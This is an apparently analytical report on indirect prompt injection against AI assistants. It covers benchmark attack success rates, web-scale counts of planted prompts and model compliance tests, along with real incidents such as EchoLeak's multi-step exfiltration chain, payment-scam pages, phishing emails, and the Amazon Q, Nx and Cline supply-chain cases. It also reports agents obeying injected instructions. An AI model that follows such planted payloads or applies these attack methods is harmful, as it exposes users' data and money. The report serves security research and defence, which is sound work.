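Gray Swan has instead tested newer models on a fixed set of attacks. Its public tracker, announced in December, includes a benchmark for indirect injection (Gray Swan, 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded in 2.3% of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The gap between models has become very large, so an attacker's results will depend heavily on which models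 his targets use.

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its test attacks come from the company's public contests. If people wrote them against earlier models, a score like Gemini 4 Argon's mainly shows that existing attacks don't transfer to it. New attacks developed against that model might succeed more often.

### How much do retries help?

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe until the attacker tries again. If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

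*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker needs 139 tries for an even chance of success at the Arena's lowest success rate of 0.5%, and eight at its highest, 8.5%. Sending email costs almost nothing, so neither number would deter an attacker who uses it.

But tries aren't independent, as two sets of benchmark results show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for up to 100 tries. The rate for one try is well above the Arena's 0.5% because Gray Swan had selected strong attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes similar figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They come from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

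| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured figures are lower because some scenarios are harder than others. Attacks succeed early in the easy ones, leaving those in which hardly anything works. The formula assumes that the hundredth try is as likely to succeed as the first, but if 99 attacks have already failed in a scenario, the next will probably fail too.

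People can also learn from their failures, which makes retries more useful than the formula predicts. In the Arena, successes against several models started to rise faster after someone had found an effective template. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a related effect in Cisco's tests, which compared single harmful requests with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. The success rate in conversations was higher on Gemini 3 Pro (73%, up from about 18%) and GPT-5.4 (nearly 25%, up from a few percent), but all three Amazon Nova models resisted the conversations better than the single requests.

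Cisco's attackers were the users, so they could see every answer, which the stranger usually can't. If his email fails, he may not learn whether Anna's assistant refused, a filter deleted the message, or Anna didn't ask for a summary. He can send another version, but he has little information about what to change.

### From an average to one chosen payload

In a mass attack, the attacker sends one payload to thousands of people instead of making thousands of different attempts on one agent. He can't predict how well that payload will do from an average over the contest's many attempts, because different mixes of success rates can produce the same 0.5% average.

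Suppose every payload works once in 200 exposures. An attacker who sends one to 10,000 assistants can expect about 50 successes. Now suppose instead that one payload in 100 works half the time and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks a payload at random will get about 5,000 successes roughly once in a hundred mailings and none the rest of the time. If he can test payloads before the mailing, trying a new one each time, he will need about 200 attempts on average to get a success. He can then send the payload that worked to all 10,000 assistants.

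The Arena's results look much more like the case with a few good payloads. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, in the same scenarios, the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Let *q* be the chance that a given payload works in its scenario. The average success rate is the mean of *q*, but the rerun rate for payloads that have already worked once is

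*rerun rate* = mean of *q*² / mean of *q*

The two are equal only if *q* is the same for every payload. If that were true of Claude Opus 4.5, reruns would have succeeded about 0.5% of the time. The actual rate was about a hundred times higher, so a small number of payloads must account for most of the successes.

This makes it hard to treat the contest's rates as an upper bound in every sense. They are high because participants knew so much about each scenario, but they are also averages that include many bad ideas a criminal wouldn't send out. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced only about 60 successes, but the 44 that the team reran on other models worked at least 44% of the time on every model. An attacker may therefore do best to develop his payload against the most robust model he can get and then send it to people who use weaker ones.

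However, the reruns changed only the model and kept the agent's instructions, the user request and the documents the same. Anna's assistant will read the payload among her own emails while doing whatever she asked, and the next recipient's assistant will have a different inbox and perhaps different tools. Neither contest measured how often one fixed text works across thousands of ordinary contexts. A 50% success rate in reruns of one scenario could be much lower in a mailing. The more precisely the payload names an action or a document, the fewer inboxes it will fit.

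The stranger can close part of this gap by opening his own accounts. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025), the grand prize winner of a contest to attack an email assistant complained that he hadn't been able to read the model's responses, since "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". The stranger can test whether a payload works on the same product that Anna uses, as often as he likes and without alerting her, but he still has to guess what is in her inbox.

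## How common are planted prompts, and do they work?

Prompts planted on public web pages have to be readable by programs, so researchers can search for them too. Since late 2025, several teams have searched billions of web pages, as well as emails and code-sharing sites, for text addressed to language models. A few have also tested whether models follow the instructions in that text.

### Counting planted prompts

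*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on a command to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping and reviewing the matches, the team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

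That is about one page in 124,000. If Anna's assistant read 100 random pages a day, it would come across one about every three and a half years. A million such assistants would together come across about 800 a day. Real assistants don't read pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, which probably appear in search results disproportionately often, but an attacker can also try to make his own page rank higher.

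The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. But they asked these services only for pages that matched their phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are.

In Common Crawl, site operators wrote 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that people posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar contributions, where an outsider can add text to somebody else's page. Greshake and colleagues had worried about attackers planting text on popular sites they don't own, but this search found little of that.

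### What the prompts ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by their apparent purpose. Some injections count in more than one row.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
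| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the prompts in the first row instruct the model to produce useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Khodayari and colleagues class them as offensive, but also found that their main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Many of the people who planted these prompts may have wanted to spoil the data of companies copying their pages without permission, which is closer to self-defence. The prompts that detect bots are more clearly defensive. A typical one tells any AI filling in a form to include a particular word, so that the site can distinguish it from a person.

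Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted the system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 prompts contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, as in David C's example of the doctored CV, although most CVs never appear on a public page.

The wording of planted prompts is very repetitive. The team found 363 templates, and 54 of them accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common, a request for random numbers, appeared on 2,722 pages across 373 hosts. But a template can appear on many pages just because one person runs a large site, and four of the ten most widespread templates were each on a single host.

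About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. An assistant given only the text of a page would never receive these injections.

Planted prompts can stay in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages they could retrieve, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. This method favours long-lived prompts because it starts from those still there in October 2025 and misses any removed earlier. When the team opened the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the 4,608 prompts in ordinary page elements had gone.

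In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage fit the page's subject, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, notes asking for fair summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

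Google found only a few prompts that tried to steal data or delete files, and they were crude. None made significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious prompts increased by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 editions of the archive. If that rate continued for a year, the number would triple. But Google compared only two snapshots and gave only the relative change, so the count could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

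Something similar seems to be true of GitHub, where programmers share code and agents increasingly sort bug reports and review changes. In November 2026, researchers from the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, reported on hidden text in 145 million GitHub items. According to Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, they found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI. Development teams had written 67% of these for their own agents, using hidden comments as a shared notepad. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in 3.4 million items. Of these attacks, 44% tried to steal credentials, and 44% targeted projects belonging to large vendors such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Malicious prompts were therefore rarer on GitHub than injections on the web, but the attackers' aims were more serious.

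### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these prompts work. They picked 100 distinct prompts at random, each with a page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise those pages. They supplied each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs, and read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| Models | Runs | Complied | Failed to produce a usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
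|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The models complied in 81 runs altogether, or 1.6%. The figure for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, represents just five runs. Because the models had no tools, compliance meant only that the summary was wrong.

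#### Why the format matters

The developer of an assistant decides what the model receives when a user asks about a web page. The model can receive the raw response (everything the server sent, including the headers), the HTML (the page's text and the markup that controls its layout), a snapshot (a structured description of the page as a browser displays it), or plain text with all the markup removed.

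| Format | Complied | Failed | Complied, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Most people who planted prompts hid them from human visitors, for example by using white text on a white background. A model that reads the page's HTML also receives the style rule that makes the text white, which is a clue that something is wrong. If software removes the markup first, the planted sentence looks like any other sentence on the page.

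Saxton (2026) describes a small test in *Hidden prompts in web content*. He published a fake council page about bin collections that listed a subscription at £52, and hid six instructions in it by different methods. The programs he used to extract the text dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including one to tell the user that the subscription was free.

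Removing markup therefore deletes some payloads and disguises the rest. This probably affected Khodayari and colleagues' plain-text result too. If some of their 100 prompts came from headers or comments, those prompts would not have reached the model in the plain-text runs, and the compliance rate for the prompts that did would be above 3.9%.

The average for each group of models also combines formats with different compliance rates. On plain text, small models complied 8.0% of the time and the other three groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. The 0.6% average for closed models is therefore too low an estimate for a developer who gives one plain text, largely because three of the four formats produced almost no compliance in that group.

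#### Errors that look like resistance

Runs with no usable answer count as runs in which the model didn't comply. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and they sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model can process at once. When that happened, the model failed before it could follow or ignore the instruction.

Leaving out the failed runs, as in the last column of the table, raises the rates for HTML and raw responses only slightly, so failures don't explain most of the difference between formats. But the small models complied most often and also failed most often, so the failures removed some of the runs in which compliance was most likely. Those models might comply more often if the pages were shorter or they could take in more text.

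#### Recognising a payload and obeying it anyway

Models pointed out the injection in 838 runs and nearly always resisted it, complying in only six (less than 1%). In one of these six, the model switched to German, as the payload specified. In others, the model warned about the text on the page but still produced the injected output. A model generates both the warning and the rest of its answer token by token, and nothing guarantees that the warning will prevent compliance.

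#### Better payloads and weaker models

These compliance rates are for payloads that people had already left on the web, most of which were crude. A payload written for a particular system can succeed much more often. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test for the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text took over an email summariser every time. The test covered only one summariser, which had no safeguards, so it is weak evidence about commercial products.

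The Radware and Technion team tried the 43 malicious GitHub texts on five models. Four never complied, and the fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, tried to carry out the attack in 8 of the 43 cases (19%). Developers often use small, fast models like this one to process large numbers of bug reports because they are cheaper, so the assistants that read the most text from strangers may be among the easiest to manipulate.

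### Payloads with a criminal purpose

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its records of web traffic for malicious planted prompts. Its report *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a page advertising military-style glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 prompts intended to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The prompts had much the same message but were hidden in different ways, so that if a filter caught one, another might get through. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which one worked on a real review system.

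Unit 42 classed 28.6% of all its detections as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 6.2% as attempts to make unauthorised payments. It rates severity by what the prompt's author asked for, because it has little information about which payloads succeed. A one-line comment telling a model to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent would obey it.

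#### Forcepoint's ten payloads

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten live web pages where Forcepoint found planted prompts. Two were meant to get money, one by having an agent send $5,000 through PayPal and the other by directing it to a donation link. One was meant to obtain an API key (a password that programs use), one to delete files, and one to send the agent to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to promote a site or its author, stop the model from answering, or change what it wrote.

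Sewani calls the PayPal payload a weapon ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the link and every step, but no agent is known to have followed its instructions. Some of the other payloads may have been innocent. The payload with a request for an API key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so the page may have been part of one. The payload that Sewani considers the most sophisticated imitated an internal control code and had the label "AI funnies". He thinks the label was meant to mislead anyone who inspected the page, but the whole payload may have been a joke.

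#### Zscaler's payment scams

The best evidence of a real criminal campaign comes from another security company, Zscaler. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as the documentation for a Python software library. The attacker filled the site with search terms so that an agent trying to fix a programming problem might find it. In hidden text, the attacker claimed that a particular error meant the user needed a $3 developer licence, and gave a link for paying by card. The site could also take a small payment in the cryptocurrency Ether and then display a fake licence key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the attacker could make money from them as well.

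Unlike most of the prompts Khodayari and colleagues collected, this payload didn't have to replace the agent's task, because paying for a licence could plausibly be the next step in fixing the error. Tan and colleagues had found that phishing emails worked best on agents when they presented the request as a step in the agent's task. The attacker also ran ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. According to SC Media, those sites gave other reasons for a small payment, such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis.

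Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. Four paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama 3. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler suggests that these payments may have come from earlier attacks. Some victims may have paid by card, which wouldn't appear in the wallet, but nobody has identified one.

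Zscaler nevertheless calls its results "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the claim stronger by stating that the campaigns caused financial losses, although the only agents known to have paid were Zscaler's own.

A second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the authoritative address. When Zscaler also gave the models the real DeBank site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read other web pages alongside it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it had no other source. An assistant that checks several sources will often find the real site, so this kind of deception probably works best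 when the impersonated business has little presence on the web.

#### Emails, malware and court filings

Barracuda, an email security company, reported a phishing campaign in October 2026 that closely resembles the stranger's attack on Anna. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that each message targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. The recipient got a password-protected attachment that would lead to malware or a stolen password. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so someone who would have skipped the email might open it.

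The assistant needs no tools for this attack, because the user carries out the harmful step. The attacker was sending phishing emails anyway, so the hidden text can add victims with almost no extra effort. Barracuda didn't give the size of the campaign, and it isn't known whether any assistant repeated the false description.

Some attackers plant prompts that they want the model to refuse. Security analysts now use models to inspect suspicious code, and a Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a malicious script that it used against a target in Ukraine. The security company ESET believes the group wanted to trigger the model's safety training so that the model would stop before it reached the harmful code. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that attackers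 had used a similar trick in Python packages in June. A model that is quick to refuse dangerous requests may be more vulnerable to this trick than a less cautious one, so a low rate of compliance with other planted prompts doesn't show that a model would resist it.

People have also tried to influence AI systems in court cases. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a petition in Brazil in which lawyers included a command telling the court's AI system to challenge their arguments only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the command. In Connecticut, a man representing himself in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group* hid white text in his filings that told any AI reader to agree with him. He lost the right to file documents electronically. The court said it didn't use AI to review filings, but the opposing lawyers might have.

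#### Tools and packages for agents

By November 2026, researchers were also finding payloads in software that people install for their agents. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the suspicious MCP servers (programs that give agents access to tools) and 26% of the suspicious agent skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) contained prompt injection or similar manipulation of a tool's description. These percentages cover only components that Ox Security had already flagged, so they don't measure how often an ordinary download contains a payload.

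One such package did change how a commercial agent behaved. El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial* reports that the security company Check Point examined Haiou, a package that people install to remove restrictions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou also altered Codex's standing instructions so that it displayed advertisements for another company's AI service when the user greeted it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recognised the injection and refused to follow it. Check Point saw no theft of company data. Because the user had installed the package, its author didn't have to wait for an agent to come across the payload.

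### Experiments or organised tooling?

Google found mostly individual site owners experimenting or playing pranks, without using the techniques that researchers had already published. Sewani, writing in the same week, thought that the shared templates on several sites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". He suspected that one template was a standard probe for finding vulnerable AI systems before sending something worse. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

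Shared wording is weak evidence of coordination, because unconnected site owners can copy the same line from a blog post. A command to ignore previous instructions has been a well-known joke since people used it on the remote-work Twitter bot in 2022. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition than Sewani did. They think the practice is becoming routine, but they say their data doesn't show coordination.

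There are better reasons to suspect that some people use tools. Google found one promotional prompt that seemed to come from an automated program for improving search rankings. Whoever wrote the advertisement that Unit 42 found labelled the hiding methods in the code as numbered layers, as though working through a list. The attacker in the first campaign that Zscaler described reused one scheme across ten repositories and a set of matching sites. Google's description fits most planted prompts, but at least one attacker went beyond experimenting and built something that could collect money.

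The reports can't be added together to count the attackers, because some sites appear in more than one report. The site with the PayPal payload is on both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, and a running-shoe site on Unit 42's list is among those that Zscaler linked to the payment scam. All three companies also sell protection against these threats, which gives them a reason to describe a payload as an attack when it might be a prank.

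### What keyword searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched mainly for commands to ignore instructions, change roles or reveal secrets, so they were bound to find mostly payloads of that kind. This weakens their conclusion that site owners and attackers rarely use subtle persuasion, even though 99% of the injections they found were direct attempts to replace the model's task. The phishing emails that worked best in Tan and colleagues' tests contained no commands of this kind, so a similar search would have missed them. Google also started from familiar phrases, so its finding that attackers are unsophisticated has the same weakness.

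Attackers can also disguise the familiar phrases. Unit 42 found letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, invisible characters inside words, commands split across several parts of a page, and scripts that assemble the payload after the page loads. A model may still be able to read the disguised text, but a program looking for an exact English phrase won't find it. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search could miss payloads in other languages and couldn't detect any in images, so they describe their count as a lower bound.

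Searches can also overcount planted prompts. Unit 42's own report opens with a directive telling AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. Because this text addresses a model on a public page, a researcher has to decide whether to count it.

Some payloads aren't in the archive. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A site can also recognise an AI agent and show the payload only to that agent, while giving the archive's crawler a harmless page. An attacker who did this would be more careful than most of the people who planted the prompts in these studies, and probably more dangerous. Searches of public pages also miss private email, where the stranger would put his payload.

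## Which attacks have reached many users at once?

Most of what is known about attacks on assistants like Anna's comes from security researchers who tried to break commercial products, and from companies explaining how someone broke theirs. In these cases, one act could reach many people through a flaw in a shared product, compromised software they installed, a link that changed what their assistants remembered, or false claims on a web page that their assistants repeated.

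Reports of such cases often give the product's total number of users, which is only the number an attacker might have been able to reach. If a million people use an assistant with a flaw, an attacker still has to get a payload to each person before that person loses anything.

### A flaw in a shared product

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the attacker only had to send the victim an email. The attack then worked like this:

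1. The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. Aim worded the instructions as though they were for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through.
2. Copilot had to read the email. It retrieves whatever seems relevant to the user's question, so Aim wrote one long email with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section.
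3. The instructions got Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the address of an image on the attacker's server.
4. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The image stayed in the answer, and the user's browser tried to load it automatically.
5. The browser could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so the attacker received the information through Microsoft's own service.

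The email also told its supposed recipient never to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions had come from.

The first three steps depended on the model's suggestibility, and the last two depended on ordinary software flaws. Without those flaws, Copilot would have shown the employee a strange answer containing the employee's own data, and the attacker would have received nothing.

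More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), but nobody is known to have received a malicious email of this kind. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a live AI product. However, its only known uses were Aim's own tests, so this report classes it as a vulnerability that Aim confirmed with a demonstration. Ravia doesn't give a success rate for those tests.

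Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure what an attacker could do with a flaw, not the harm it has caused, so a flaw that nobody has used can still score close to 10.

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished repairing it about four months later, in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft had fixed an earlier flaw in the same product in July 2024, about five months after its discovery in February. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could exploit that earlier flaw to make Copilot retrieve private data and hide it in a link, although the user had to click it.

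Those are long periods for a serious flaw to remain open, and a flaw in a shared product can expose all its users. But the product's owner can also fix it for all of them at once. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer without anyone installing an update.

Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, while Reddy and Gujral say only that there was no evidence of real attacks. The second claim is weaker because this kind of theft can be hard to detect. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, let an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a user's Gmail and send the results to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the service's own servers, so monitoring on the victim's computer could miss it. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and a fix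 followed in early August. There was no known campaign against users of Deep Research either.

#### Demonstrations in 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

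The model carried out a task its developer had written, so the attack didn't depend on tricking it. But to attack many people this way, someone would first have to get a malicious extension into their browsers.

Salt Labs needed only an email to attack Manus, an agent that people can connect to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised a plainly written payload and warned the user. Salt Labs then disguised a harmless piece of program code with an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the email, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

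A warning may therefore come too late, even when the agent recognises an attack. An attacker could have sent the same email to every Manus user whose address he had, but only Salt Labs is known to have tried it.

### Tampered software

An attacker can reach many users at once by changing software they already trust. Programmers install packages and extensions from public registries, and their machines often fetch new versions automatically. Anyone who can publish a version under a trusted name can therefore run code on all those machines. In 2025 and 2026, attackers did this to three popular programming tools, and each case also involved instructions to a language model.

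#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to their editor as an extension. In July 2025, a hacker added a prompt to the extension's code. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

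The hacker got in through an ordinary mistake. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that Amazon's build system used an access token (a kind of password for programs) with more permissions than it needed. The token let the hacker add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

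The code reached users but didn't run, because it contained a syntax error. AWS found that it had changed nothing in any customer's systems. The error stopped the code before any model could follow or refuse the instruction, so it is unknown what the agents would have done.

Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentions speculation that a working prompt might have put a million developers at risk. But a million is the figure for all developers who use Amazon Q, and Amazon hasn't said how many installed the affected version.

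Amazon probably took about a week to fix the extension. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the compromised release to 17 July, its discovery to 23 July and the corrected version to 24 July. Tom's Hardware suggests that Amazon removed the prompt on 18 July, but removing it from the repository wouldn't have removed it from users' machines. Unlike Copilot's users, Amazon Q's users had to install an update.

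#### Nx

The attack on Nx did far more damage. Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript programs, with about 6 million installations a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, installing one of them started a script that searched the computer for sensitive data and uploaded it to a public page on GitHub. The script also tried to use any AI tools on the computer, including Claude and Gemini.

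The attackers had obtained Nx's publishing token without using AI. GitHub projects can run automated jobs, called workflows, when an outsider proposes a change. One of Nx's workflows checked the title of each proposed change and inserted it into a system command. The attackers submitted a title containing their own commands, and the workflow ran them. SQL injection exploits the same kind of mistake. The attackers then used the workflow's excessive permissions to start a second workflow and steal the token.

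The AI tools seem to have contributed little. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked passwords, found 366 systems on which the malware had tried to use AI tools. The malware prompted the tools to write an inventory to a particular file, but only 95 of the systems (26%) had that file. GitGuardian thinks many of the tools refused, and some objected to what looked like password theft. Some of the other failures may have had technical causes, such as a tool that wasn't logged in.

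The rest of the script did a lot of harm by itself. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the leaked data included more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files. GitHub disabled the public pages after about eight hours, but anyone could have copied the data by then. Over the following days, attackers used stolen credentials to expose private code. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes one organisation with more than 700 leaked repositories. According to Digitpatrox's *AI-powered malware hit 2,180 GitHub accounts in “s1ngularity” attack*, Wiz counted 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 repositories in total.

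Strumpflohner says the malicious packages were available for four hours, while StepSecurity puts it at just over five. Both are much shorter than Microsoft's four months. But removing the packages didn't disable the stolen tokens, and a new round of leaks began on 31 August, five days after the attack.

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* discusses Nx and Amazon Q together as cases of malware that carries prompts for a language model. In both, the attacker got code onto the victim's computer before any model was involved. The stranger, by contrast, has no way in except through Anna's assistant.

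#### Cline

The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, probably began with prompt injection. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a workflow in which Claude read each new bug report on GitHub and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine running the workflow.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing this in his own copy of the project. He wrote a bug report and used its title to tell Claude that it needed to install a helper program before continuing. The program contained his own code. Claude installed it in every test.

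The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to attack in Gray Swan's Arena, but Cline's workflow had made it much easier to fool. The workflow copied the bug report's title into the prompt Cline's developers had written, so Claude received the attacker's words as part of its task rather than as a document it had fetched. Installing a tool was also a plausible step in that task, and Claude couldn't tell what the program would do because the program's code ran automatically during installation.

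This workflow could only read the project's code and respond to reports, so running code in it wasn't enough to publish a new version of Cline. But it shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with another workflow that published Cline every night. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that an attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, and then replace them with malicious ones. When the publishing workflow loaded these files, the attacker's code could steal that workflow's tokens.

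Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. Meanwhile, anyone could see his test project. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what happened next from GitHub's public records. On 28 January, someone using the name "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the I, copied Khan's payload into a real bug report for Cline. Five minutes later, they closed the report and changed its title to "user error".

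Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to revoke its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, Khan passed on a warning from an anonymous person who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

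The new version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer without asking. Cline found no other changes and no sign that anyone had taken user data. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had tested another company's project that invited such attempts. He still objects to Cline's low severity rating, because the attacker could have published anything.

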